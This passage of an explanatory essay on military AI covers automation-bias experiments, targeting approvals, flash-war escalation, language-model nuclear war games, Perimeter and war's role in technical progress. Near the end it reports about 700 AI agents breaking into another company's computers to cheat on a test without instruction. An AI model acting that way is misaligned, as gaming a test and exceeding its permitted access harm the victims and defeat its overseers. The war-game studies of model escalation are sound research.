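Experiments can measure how often people follow bad advice, which cases like these cannot show because outsiders see only the mistakes that become public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest such experiment in a military setting, with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn varied how reliable the adviser was supposed to be.

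Knowledge of AI made a large difference. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore do harm by leading officers to trust the software without teaching them enough to question it. The difficulty of the task and people's self-confidence also mattered.

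In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed participants images of targets, then asked them to judge whether one was an enemy or a civilian and choose whether to fire. A robot then gave deliberately worthless advice by agreeing or disagreeing at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

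Professionals may be more resistant. In a 2024 experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7 percent of cases it led them to abandon a correct assessment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the errors worse.

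These results differ partly because Holbrook's robot was useless, while the pathologists' software was mostly right. Neither experiment tested targeteers, the specialists who select and check targets, and no participant had a commander waiting for an answer. Still, the experiments suggest that how often people give in to bad advice varies considerably.

### When an approval is a decision

An army that published only how often its officers reject proposals would not show whether their review makes strikes more accurate. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and two officers each review the list and reject 100. The first picks them at random and removes about 5 wrong targets, leaving about 45 among the 900 strikes, so the error rate is still about 5 percent. The second removes 40 wrong targets and 60 correct ones, leaving 10 wrong. Both officers rejected 10 percent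 of the proposals, but only the second made the strikes more accurate.

To do what the second officer does, a person needs information from outside the proposal. Checking a recent satellite image might have saved the school in Minab, but spending more time on the outdated entry would not have. The person also needs to be free to refuse, which is hard to arrange on the first day of a war if commanders want as many targets as possible.

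By this standard, if the accounts of the ignored warnings are accurate, the senior commanders who approved the Minab strike did decide, because they had the authority to refuse and a reason to check, but chose speed. An analyst further down who saw only an entry that looked valid had much less choice. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name on Lavender's list had hardly any, because that was too little time to find a reason to refuse.

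Software could also give people better grounds for rejecting a target. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing target entries with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to review. Such a check might well have flagged the school. But the entries in the target database were already marked as old, and the commanders went ahead.

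## Could AI push a crisis into a war that no leader chose?

The officers who approved strikes in Gaza and Iran were fighting wars that their governments had chosen. AI could also help start or widen a war that no government intended. The most likely way is for two states' automated defences to fire on each other before anyone in either capital knows what has happened. No war is known to have started like this, so the evidence comes from simulations, near misses and other fast systems.

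In early December 2026, The Economist argued that robotic military systems can decide faster than people can judge the consequences, according to RBC's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026) ("The Economist Warned of Wars That People Won't Have Time to Stop"). A clash between two armies that use AI could then escalate out of control.

### How two automated forces could start a war

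Suppose states A and B patrol a disputed strait, and both let software defend their ships without human approval. One of A's drones loses its satellite signal and drifts towards one of B's ships. B's software classifies the drone as an attacker and shoots it down. A's software is programmed to destroy any radar that guides fire at A's forces, so it hits the ship's radar and kills several sailors. B's software treats the loss of the radar as the start of a larger attack and fires at A's launchers. Each response follows rules that somebody approved in peacetime. By the time the two presidents hear about the clash, people are dead on both sides, and each president's staff can point to something the other side did first.

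The faster each side responds, the more a crisis can change before leaders understand it. If each response is k times as strong as the one before, n responses change the force by a factor of kⁿ. Suppose leaders need ten minutes to find out what is happening. In that time, officers who take five minutes over each response would make two, while software that responds every ten seconds would make 60.

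| Each response compared with the one before | After 2 responses (officers) | After 60 responses (software) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% weaker | 0.81 times the original force | 0.002 times |
| Equally strong | 1 | 1 |
| 10% stronger | 1.21 times | 304 times |

Real forces would run out of missiles long before they reached 304 times the first shot. But the table shows that speed only magnifies whatever tendency people have built into the rules. Software that always responded with slightly less force than the provocation would end a clash sooner than officers could.

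In an article for CSIS, James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, warns that software can raise false alarms in conditions it was not designed for, which could set off a spiral of escalation. Johnson adds that tactical decisions always have strategic effects. An army that automates only its local defences may therefore still let software make decisions that affect foreign policy.

### The comparison with a flash crash

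In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls such a conflict a "flash war", after the flash crashes that trading software has caused on stock markets.

The best-known crash came on 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell by 5 or 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. An investment firm's program was selling a large number of futures contracts, which are bets on the whole market. It sold faster as trading grew busier, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which made trading busier still. The exchange's software then halted trading in these contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

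A war would lack some of these safeguards. No authority can halt both armies the way an exchange can halt trading, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. Switching off an automated system is also riskier in war, because a captain who switches off a ship's defences may lose the ship, while a trading firm that switches off its program loses some business.

Other differences make a flash war less likely. Trading programs can act thousands of times a second, whereas ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move, and crews have to reload their launchers. Cyberattacks come closer to the speed of a market. The 2010 crash also ended without a government decision, while a clash at sea becomes a war only if governments keep fighting once they know about it. Leaders would still have that choice, but they would have to make it after their own people had died and without knowing whether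 the other side had meant to attack.

### The first war games with language models

Researchers have also tested what happens when language models take the place of leaders. The early studies used models that are now obsolete, but they established the methods and raised the main worry.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had copies of one model run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and some of the jumps were sudden and hard to predict. Developers had trained four of the models to be safe and helpful. Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2 percent of each one's actions, and two never launched any. The fifth model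 was a version of GPT-4 without that training, and about 7 percent of its actions were nuclear attacks.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models. Both played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan in which an American AI weapon misfires and kills Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the more advanced GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only ten and nine. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did, and their discussions had what the researchers called a "farcical harmony".

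Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the alarm was premature. They reran the eight-nation game with a small model that had little safety training. When they told it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and its nuclear attacks stopped. They changed fewer than 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800. An army could do the same, but one that feared looking weak could just as easily make the model more aggressive.

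### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

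At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

All-out nuclear war broke out in three games, and in two of them no player had chosen it. Payne had programmed the simulation to replace some moves with more violent ones, to represent technical failures and misunderstandings. Only the side that had made the move learned of the change. GPT-5.2 had ordered limited nuclear strikes in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other, and simulated accidents turned both into all-out attacks.

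Each nuclear-level move carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of such an accident, so a player who made ten of these moves had a 40 to 80 percent chance of at least one accident. The games show how a leader who repeatedly escalates to the brink of war, intending to stop there, can end up in one. Payne chose the accident rates, so the results don't measure how often real accidents would happen.

Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and it gained more the further it out-escalated its rival, so a model trying to win had a reason to use nuclear weapons. But the rules did not make nuclear war inevitable. In one game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going further than nuclear threats.

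### One model, three different answers

Two studies from August 2026 help show how much such results depend on the question the models are asked. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in what the prompt described as an academic game. Each model advised a nuclear power in the last round of a contest with a non-nuclear country that could not retaliate. The prompt said the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians.

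Five of the nine models launched in most runs, regardless of the language or the state of the contest. For others, the launch rate depended heavily on the language. With the two sides level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which the model had to reason. It launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. References to the moral consequences of a strike were also much more common in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which has many words for the victims and remains of the 1945 bombings, may explain the difference, but nobody outside the companies can check the training data.

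Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used real countries and a wider range of questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In its answers on escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time and to threaten their use 8 to 22 percent of the time. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States.

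All three of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against another one over many turns | In 64% of games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move against a country that could not retaliate | In 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five options for a nuclear power | In under 2% of answers |

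Part of the gap comes from the difference between counting turns and counting games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them in about 28 percent of such games. The rest presumably comes from the different rules and wording. None of these figures reliably measures GPT-5.2's real willingness to start a nuclear war.

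### What the games can and cannot show

The games can show that a model is unreliable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such a model would be a dangerous adviser even if its average answer were sensible, because a president would probably ask only once.

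The games cannot show what a government would do. Researchers prompt the models to play leaders, often with instructions to win, and the models face no real consequences for bad choices, such as losing a city or an election. War on the Rocks describes the results of traditional war games as human data, since players bring their careers, professional habits and attitudes to risk. Games between two programs lack these influences. Fixed menus of options also leave out much of diplomacy. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to some of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

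A language model is more likely to advise a president or a president's staff than to take the president's place, which nobody proposes. Automation bias could make them follow its advice. Jensen and colleagues leave to future research whether a model's tendencies change people's decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider's games at Stanford University come closer to the real problem, because people play the American and Chinese leaders and AI helps their forces to fight. Keating (2026) took part in one and concluded in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that real leaders might soon face the same decisions.

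Passing such tests would not prove a model safe either. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), there is still no way to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### Petrov and the case for people

The most famous argument for keeping people in charge comes from an incident on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. He reported the alert as a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

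Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But relations between the two countries were very bad that month, and his report spared Soviet leaders a decision they would have had to make in minutes.

Petrov's case is weaker evidence against today's software than it seems. He compared the satellite warning with other evidence, and a well-designed program could do that too. He also had good reason to distrust a system that had only just entered service. An officer would find it much harder to doubt a system that had been right for ten years, so better machines could make it less likely that anyone acts as Petrov did.

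### People also escalate without machines

Leaders chose to invade Ukraine in 2022 and to attack Iran in 2026, and no known clash between automated systems forced either decision.

People have also lost control of events with much older technology. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the German army only against Russia, but his chief of staff said it was too late to change a plan built on railway timetables. Historians still dispute how far Germany's leaders wanted the wider war that followed. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. President Kennedy did not retaliate, but he had hours to think, which he might not have had if software had been in charge of the response.

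Human players can escalate simulated crises too. The American war game Proud Prophet, played in 1983, ended in a nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked its participants and helped to move American policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war once it had begun. A model's record of escalation therefore means little without a comparison with people in the same game, and of these studies only the one by Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison.

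### Could better information calm a crisis?

AI might make accidental war less likely if it helps leaders understand what is happening. In the imaginary strait, a program that quickly recognised that the drone's navigation had failed could have stopped the clash before anyone died. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that advanced systems could explore many possible crises and show leaders where escalation tends to get out of control. It argues that people should keep the final judgment, but that refusing to use AI for analysis is itself a risk.

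CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* makes a related case against the fear of flash wars. It argues that a state that can process more information is more likely to spot both risks and opportunities. But one of those opportunities may be the chance to attack first, which weakens the argument.

Better information calms a crisis when it corrects a mistake about an attack, but it can inflame one when it reveals a weakness. For example, a country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can wait to see whether an alarm is false, because it could still retaliate after a real attack. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses whether future AI could make the oceans transparent, exposing these submarines. If it did, each side would know more about the other, but both would have a stronger reason to fire before losing their submarines.

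### What nuclear powers have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two governments had said so together. The statement is not a treaty and gives neither side a way to inspect the other's command systems.

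Russia already has a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union put it into service in the mid-1980s, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers. In their accounts, leaders switch it on during a crisis. It then uses sensors to check for nuclear explosions on Russian territory and monitors whether the military command is still in contact. If it detects explosions and the command is silent, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew can fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

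By these accounts, people still take the last step. Soviet leaders reportedly considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Russia has not revealed whether it has since added AI or changed the crew's role.

Perimeter may even make a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who fear that a surprise attack will kill them have a reason to fire as soon as they receive a warning. If they trust that retaliation will follow their deaths, they can wait to see whether the warning is true. ChinaTalk also raises the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

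AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to machines, and sees the danger in arms races, miscalculation and machine speed. Another of Schneider's games gives some reason to doubt that prediction. It was played in 115 sessions, and the players included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Schneider said that players who feared losing contact with their nuclear forces often wanted to automate the launch. This was only a game, but the same fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

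The promises also cover only the final decision. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still depend on software for the warning, the estimate of the enemy's intentions and the list of options. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) that the Pentagon appeared to have no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command. Experts quoted in the article worry most that armies find it increasingly hard to separate nuclear decisions from conventional ones. None of the promises would stop two navies from automating the defence of their ships.

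## Does war still drive technical progress?

Military programmes produced the satellites that raised the false alarm in 1983 and the rockets that would carry Perimeter's launch orders, but companies that sell software to the public developed the language models that officers now consult. If armies no longer produce the most important machines, war may seem less likely to lead to machines replacing people.

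In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the American economist Ruttan (2006) concluded that changes in industry made military procurement unlikely to be an important source of revolutionary technologies again "in the absence of a major war". This leaves open the possibility that a major war would restart the process. Others make a narrower claim about where inventions come from. NATO (2020) describes recent digital progress as emerging mainly from the commercial sector, and Rossiter and Layton write that companies with consumers in mind make many of today's key advances. That does not settle whether a war would speed up invention.

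"War drives progress" can mean that fighting makes people invent faster. It can also mean that militaries fund research nobody else would, even in peacetime, or that military demand leads engineers to work on bombers when they might have worked on trains. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

### Radar, reactors and computers

British engineers showed in 1935 that they could detect a bomber by the radio waves it reflected. The government feared air attack and paid for a chain of coastal radar stations, much of which was working before the war began in 1939. The war then led to rapid improvements in radar. In 1940 British physicists built the cavity magnetron, which produced powerful short-wavelength radio waves and made radar small enough to fit in an aircraft. American laboratories and factories used the magnetron to develop many kinds of radar equipment. The microwave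 oven, a classic civilian spin-off of military technology, also came out of radar research.

Nuclear power also began in peacetime, when two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938. The US Army started its bomb project in June 1942, built three new cities for it and tested a weapon in July 1945. A private company would probably not have done any of this.

Military demand then influenced the design of civilian nuclear power stations. In 1950 the US Navy chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine. According to Ruttan, the decision to build a similar reactor for a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, followed directly from the Navy's choice. Two designs of this type became the industry standards, and by the mid-1960s American companies had stopped experimenting with others. An electricity company needs a cheap and safe reactor rather than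 the compact one a submarine requires. Concerns about safety, health and the environment halted the industry's growth by the end of the 1970s, though it is unknown whether another design would have done better.

The Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, but its builders finished it too late to use in the Second World War. Its first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. The Korean War prompted IBM to enter the commercial computer market, and work on an Air Force defence network encouraged the company to build computers with transistors.

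The internet owed little to any particular war. In the late 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began linking distant computers so that researchers could share them. ARPA's money made the internet possible, but neither the agency nor the network's designers expected that it would take another quarter of a century to realise its potential, or that people would use it mainly for personal and commercial email.

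### How a large customer makes technology cheaper

Armies have also helped new technologies by buying them while they were still expensive. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 while researching better components for communications. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development. As late as 1960, military buyers accounted for almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales. They also required a second supplier for each component, which helped new firms enter the industry.

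Ruttan's main explanation is that these purchases gave manufacturers experience, which lowered their unit costs, an effect called the learning curve. Suppose the cost of a chip falls by 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubles. If armies have bought a share m of all those chips, manufacturers have made 1/(1 − m) times as many as civilians bought.

| Military share of all purchases | Total output compared with civilian purchases alone | Cost of a chip compared with civilian purchases alone |
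|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | 60% |
| 50% | 2 times | 80% |
| 2% | 1.02 times | 99% |

When armies buy 80 percent of chips, civilians pay 40 percent less for theirs than they would without military purchases. The real benefit would be larger, because civilians would have bought fewer chips at the higher price, and manufacturers would have gained less experience. An army that buys 2 percent of chips barely changes their cost. For this reason alone, armies probably matter less to AI than they did to early semiconductors.

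### Would it have happened anyway?

Ruttan studied the history of aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries, and concluded that each would have developed substantially later without military and defence-related support. This is a historical judgment about what would otherwise have happened. It looks stronger than it is because all six technologies had military sponsors, so a study of them would find that those sponsors mattered.

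Ruttan also gives counterexamples. The early development of electric power took place entirely in the private sector, and the electricity industry accounted for nearly half of American productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s. Foundations and mostly civilian government agencies paid for the research behind biotechnology. When American and Soviet defence agencies wanted to explore biological weapons, they had to go to universities and health laboratories for expertise.

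Even the internet may have depended less on ARPA than Ruttan thought. He saw no other organisation prepared to support the project, but Donald Davies, at Britain's civilian National Physical Laboratory, independently worked out in the mid-1960s how to send data in small packets, the method the internet uses. The World Wide Web came from CERN, a civilian physics laboratory. A global network would probably have emerged without ARPA, though it might have arrived later and worked differently.

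In these histories, wars rarely produced the original ideas. Fission, radar and the basic science of jet engines all date from the 1930s. Because they were at war or feared it, governments paid to turn ideas into machines at a speed and cost that no business would have accepted.

### Measuring the effect

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the American research effort in the Second World War. They gathered data on every invention the office funded, then compared later patenting between the places and technologies that had received more of its money and those that had received less.

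The money helped to create clusters of high-technology firms across the United States, with more new companies and more jobs, and the gains lasted until at least the 1970s. The clusters seem to have sustained themselves because researchers and firms benefit from being near one another. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the fields that the office had supported.

This is good evidence that military money can build an industry and set its direction, but weaker evidence that the war increased the total amount of invention. Some counties may have gained engineers because others lost them, and comparing counties cannot fully separate this movement from an overall increase in invention. It is also impossible to know what the same scientists would have discovered if they had spent those years on something else.

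In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked whether public research money displaces private money or attracts more of it. They used data on French firms and on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Simply comparing public and private funding would be misleading, because governments may give money to industries that are about to grow anyway. So they looked at the changes in public funding predicted by changes in national defence budgets. If a government raises its defence research budget because of a foreign threat, aerospace firms usually get a large part of the increase whatever their commercial prospects.

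One study found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led businesses to spend about 5 percent more of their own money on research, and that productivity also rose. In an industry where the government funds $10 million of research and businesses fund $100 million, an extra $1 million from the government would lead businesses to spend about $5 million more.

The estimate does not transfer easily to AI, where businesses pay for nearly everything. If the government's part were only $100,000, the same percentages would imply that an extra $10,000 of public money brings in $5 million, which is absurd. The result also doesn't show that a government has to spend the money on weapons. Economists use defence budgets because the budgets change for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. An equal increase in civilian research funding might have attracted as much private money.

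### Who pays for research now

US federal funding of research and development peaked in 1964 at 1.86 percent of GDP, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency. That was about two-thirds of all US spending on research and development. By 2024 the federal share was below a fifth. The figures below are adjusted for inflation and come mostly from NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, whose 2024 figures are estimates.

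| | 1964 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal share of American research and development | About 67% | 19% |
| Federal funding, in 2017 dollars | $78 billion | $148 billion |
| Part of it that businesses carried out | $45 billion | $28 billion |
| Part of it that universities carried out | $6 billion | $46 billion |

Federal research funding nearly doubled in real terms, while funding from other sources, mostly businesses, grew about sixteenfold. Federal money also shifted away from companies, which could use what they learned in civilian products. The companies' share fell from more than half in 1964 to 19 percent in 2024, while funding for university research grew more than sevenfold. Companies therefore have fewer chances to turn a government contract into a commercial product, as Boeing did in the 1950s when an Air Force order for a jet tanker solved the problem of financing its 707 airliner.

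Defence receives about half of the federal research and development budget. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function* puts defence R&D at $105.7 billion for fiscal 2024, roughly a tenth of all American research and development. The figure fell to $96.7 billion in 2025, and the government proposed $93.4 billion for 2026. The Pentagon's budget for research, development, testing and evaluation is larger, presumably because it includes more late-stage testing and upgrades. The Congressional Research Service puts it at $143.7 billion for fiscal 2025.

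Private spending is far larger than both figures. SSTI's *Useful Stats*, which reports a newer official survey, puts research and development by American businesses at $765 billion in 2024. ORF Middle East estimates that the largest cloud companies may spend $600 to $750 billion in 2026, mostly to build capacity for AI. The Pentagon's whole research and testing budget equals 19 to 24 percent of that. The comparison is rough, because a data centre is an investment and not a research project. But AI laboratories need data centres for research, and no defence ministry has spent anything close to this amount on them.

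These are American figures. China draws the line between civilian and military research differently, and Russia publishes too little for a similar comparison.

### Why Ruttan expected a slowdown

Ruttan had reasons beyond the size of the budget. After the Cold War, the Pentagon concentrated on shorter-term missions and had less reason to invest in large scientific projects. In 1993 it ended its long effort to keep several contractors competing to make similar products. Mergers followed, and the number of contractors with sales above $1 billion fell from fifteen that year to four in 1996. Ruttan also thought that officials such as Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, had more freedom with money and people than any later administrator would get.

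Ruttan thought private companies would not fill the gap, because a radical technology can take decades to pay off and much of the benefit goes to other firms. Few companies have investors who will wait even ten years. He therefore expected fewer general-purpose technologies and slower growth.

Ruttan was partly wrong about AI. Companies have paid for the most expensive part of its development, and investors have accepted very large losses. But they did so only after governments and universities had supported the field for half a century and a commercial return was foreseeable. Ruttan admitted that an author writing in the mid-1970s would have attached little importance to the AI research that the Pentagon had funded since the early 1960s.

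### The origins of today's AI

The chips behind modern AI came from civilian companies. Nvidia and its competitors developed graphics chips for video games, which need huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, need similar calculations. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two gaming cards and won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 researchers working mostly at Google introduced the transformer, the design used in nearly all language models, and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French.

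The US military also funded earlier work in the same history. The Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron, a neural network of the late 1950s, and helped to fund the 1986 paper that popularised the standard way of training such networks. In the early 2000s ARPA, by then called DARPA, supported a Stanford project that let programmers use graphics chips for general calculations. The project's leader later created Nvidia's software for the same purpose. The Google team also judged its translations with a scoring method that IBM had developed with some DARPA funding.

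The Navy and DARPA contributed to the transformer by supporting neural networks and machine translation long before either made much money, but calling it a military invention would be an exaggeration. No officer asked for it, and most of the people who worked on it were trying to improve Google's products. If research takes 30 or 50 years to produce results, the small military share of spending today is weak evidence of who will deserve credit for the technology of the 2060s.

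### What war has sped up in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best current evidence that fighting itself speeds up technology. *The Coming Storm of Autonomous War Robots and the West's Dangerous Phobias* (2024), an opinion paper from Israel's BESA Center, called the war a "super-accelerator" of cheap, mass-produced military robots, made even by groups with little money or technical ability. In *The Digital War Is the New Reality* (2026), Baluyevsky, a former chief of the Russian General Staff, and Pukhov write that no expert would deny the "drone revolution". They urge Russia to adapt quickly, so their statement is partly an admission that it had been too slow.

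But the war has mostly sped up the adaptation of civilian technology. Hobbyists flew small drones before armies used them as weapons, telecommunications companies had been laying fibre-optic cable for decades, and the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was a commercial Nvidia product. This military use of civilian technology is called spin-on, the reverse of spin-off. Any rich army could have bought the same parts in 2021 and built millions of first-person-view drones, but none did until soldiers were dying for lack of them.

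Engineers also learn from combat which problems to work on. Jamming gave them a reason to improve software that can steer a drone without a radio link, which matters less for civilian uses such as aerial filming. Each side can test a change against a real enemy within weeks, which peacetime programmes cannot do. Some of the results may return to civilian life, for instance in drones that can navigate when satellite signals fail. So far the war has clearly produced better weapons, but it is much less clear that it has produced a new general-purpose technology.

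### Military budgets for AI

Armed forces are also starting to spend heavily on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy, the first time it had given the field its own budget line. Most of it was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so only part of the money would pay for research.

The request equals about 2 percent of what the cloud companies may spend in 2026. It could still have a large effect in fields that civilians neglect, such as recognising decoys, coordinating weapons under jamming or keeping a damaged drone in the air. Armies can decide how people use AI in war without financing all of it. They can take a commercial model and pay for the sensors, data and software that make it part of a weapon.

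Military demand can set the direction of a small but dangerous part of AI, though it has little influence on how fast AI advances overall.

### What civilian leadership means for human control

Companies lead in AI, and they can develop much of what a machine would need to replace a staff officer without any army asking them to. Their lead is therefore little reassurance to people who fear a machine that can run a war. A business that wants an AI agent to manage a long project needs it to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, and a military headquarters would want the same abilities. Armed forces already use technology developed for civilians. Game players paid for the chips that now guide weapons, and American officers used Claude, a commercial model, in planning strikes on Iran.

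Civilian leadership probably also spreads AI faster. A government that builds a weapon in its own laboratory usually tries to keep it secret, while a company wants as many customers as it can get. NATO describes the result as a democratisation of technologies that people could also use as weapons. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) finds the effects on arms control, nonproliferation and counterterrorism increasingly worrying. Arms control is harder because inspectors cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it will run a shop's website or a drone.

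The spread of software does not give every state an equal chance, because someone still has to manufacture the robots. According to a summary by Vision of Humanity, Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google Cloud and Airbus Defence and Space, argues that if uncrewed systems do most of the fighting, military power becomes the capacity to combine AI with robotics and mass-produce the result. Urbanski thinks that capacity now belongs mainly to China, whose shrinking population gives it a further reason to automate. Ferguson similarly thinks that much depends on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors. On this view, electronics and car factories may matter more in a long war than weapons laboratories.

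Companies gain political weight too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He held no public office, but his refusal affected a military operation. People made the decision in both cases, so power had moved to company owners and employees, not to machines.

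That power has limits. Maven continued without Google, and other companies supplied what the Pentagon needed. A government that felt seriously threatened could also order companies to give the military priority, or take over their data centres itself. Rossiter and Layton cite research showing that outside threats make societies more willing to bear the costs and risks of new technology. They add that governments in an intense rivalry may pursue even outlandish projects for fear that the other side will succeed first.

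Ruttan's exception for a major war therefore matters. Companies came to lead in AI during a long period without direct war between the great powers. A war between the United States and China could put the best models, chips and engineers under military direction within months. Generals would then have the means to automate their decisions and a strong reason to do so quickly.

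## Is a machine uprising a realistic danger?

Nobody has caught an AI system attempting an uprising. But in July 2026, about 700 AI agents worked together to break into another company's computers because they were trying to cheat on a test. No person had told them to do this. The danger of an uprising depends largely on whether behaviour like this could grow into something worse.

### Where the fear comes from

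In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a professor convinces a country that machines are evolving faster than people and will eventually enslave them. The citizens destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, governments arm artificial workers as soldiers, and the workers later kill every human but one. They then find they cannot make more of themselves because someone has burned the formula. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a military computer network starts a nuclear war against the people who built it.

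Such stories seem to affect political opinions. For *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Young and Carpenter (2018) asked Americans about autonomous weapons and about the films they had seen. People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to the weapons. This could mean that people who already distrust machines enjoy such films. But Young and Carpenter also reminded some participants of popular culture before asking for their views, and the reminder strengthened the effect among heavy viewers.

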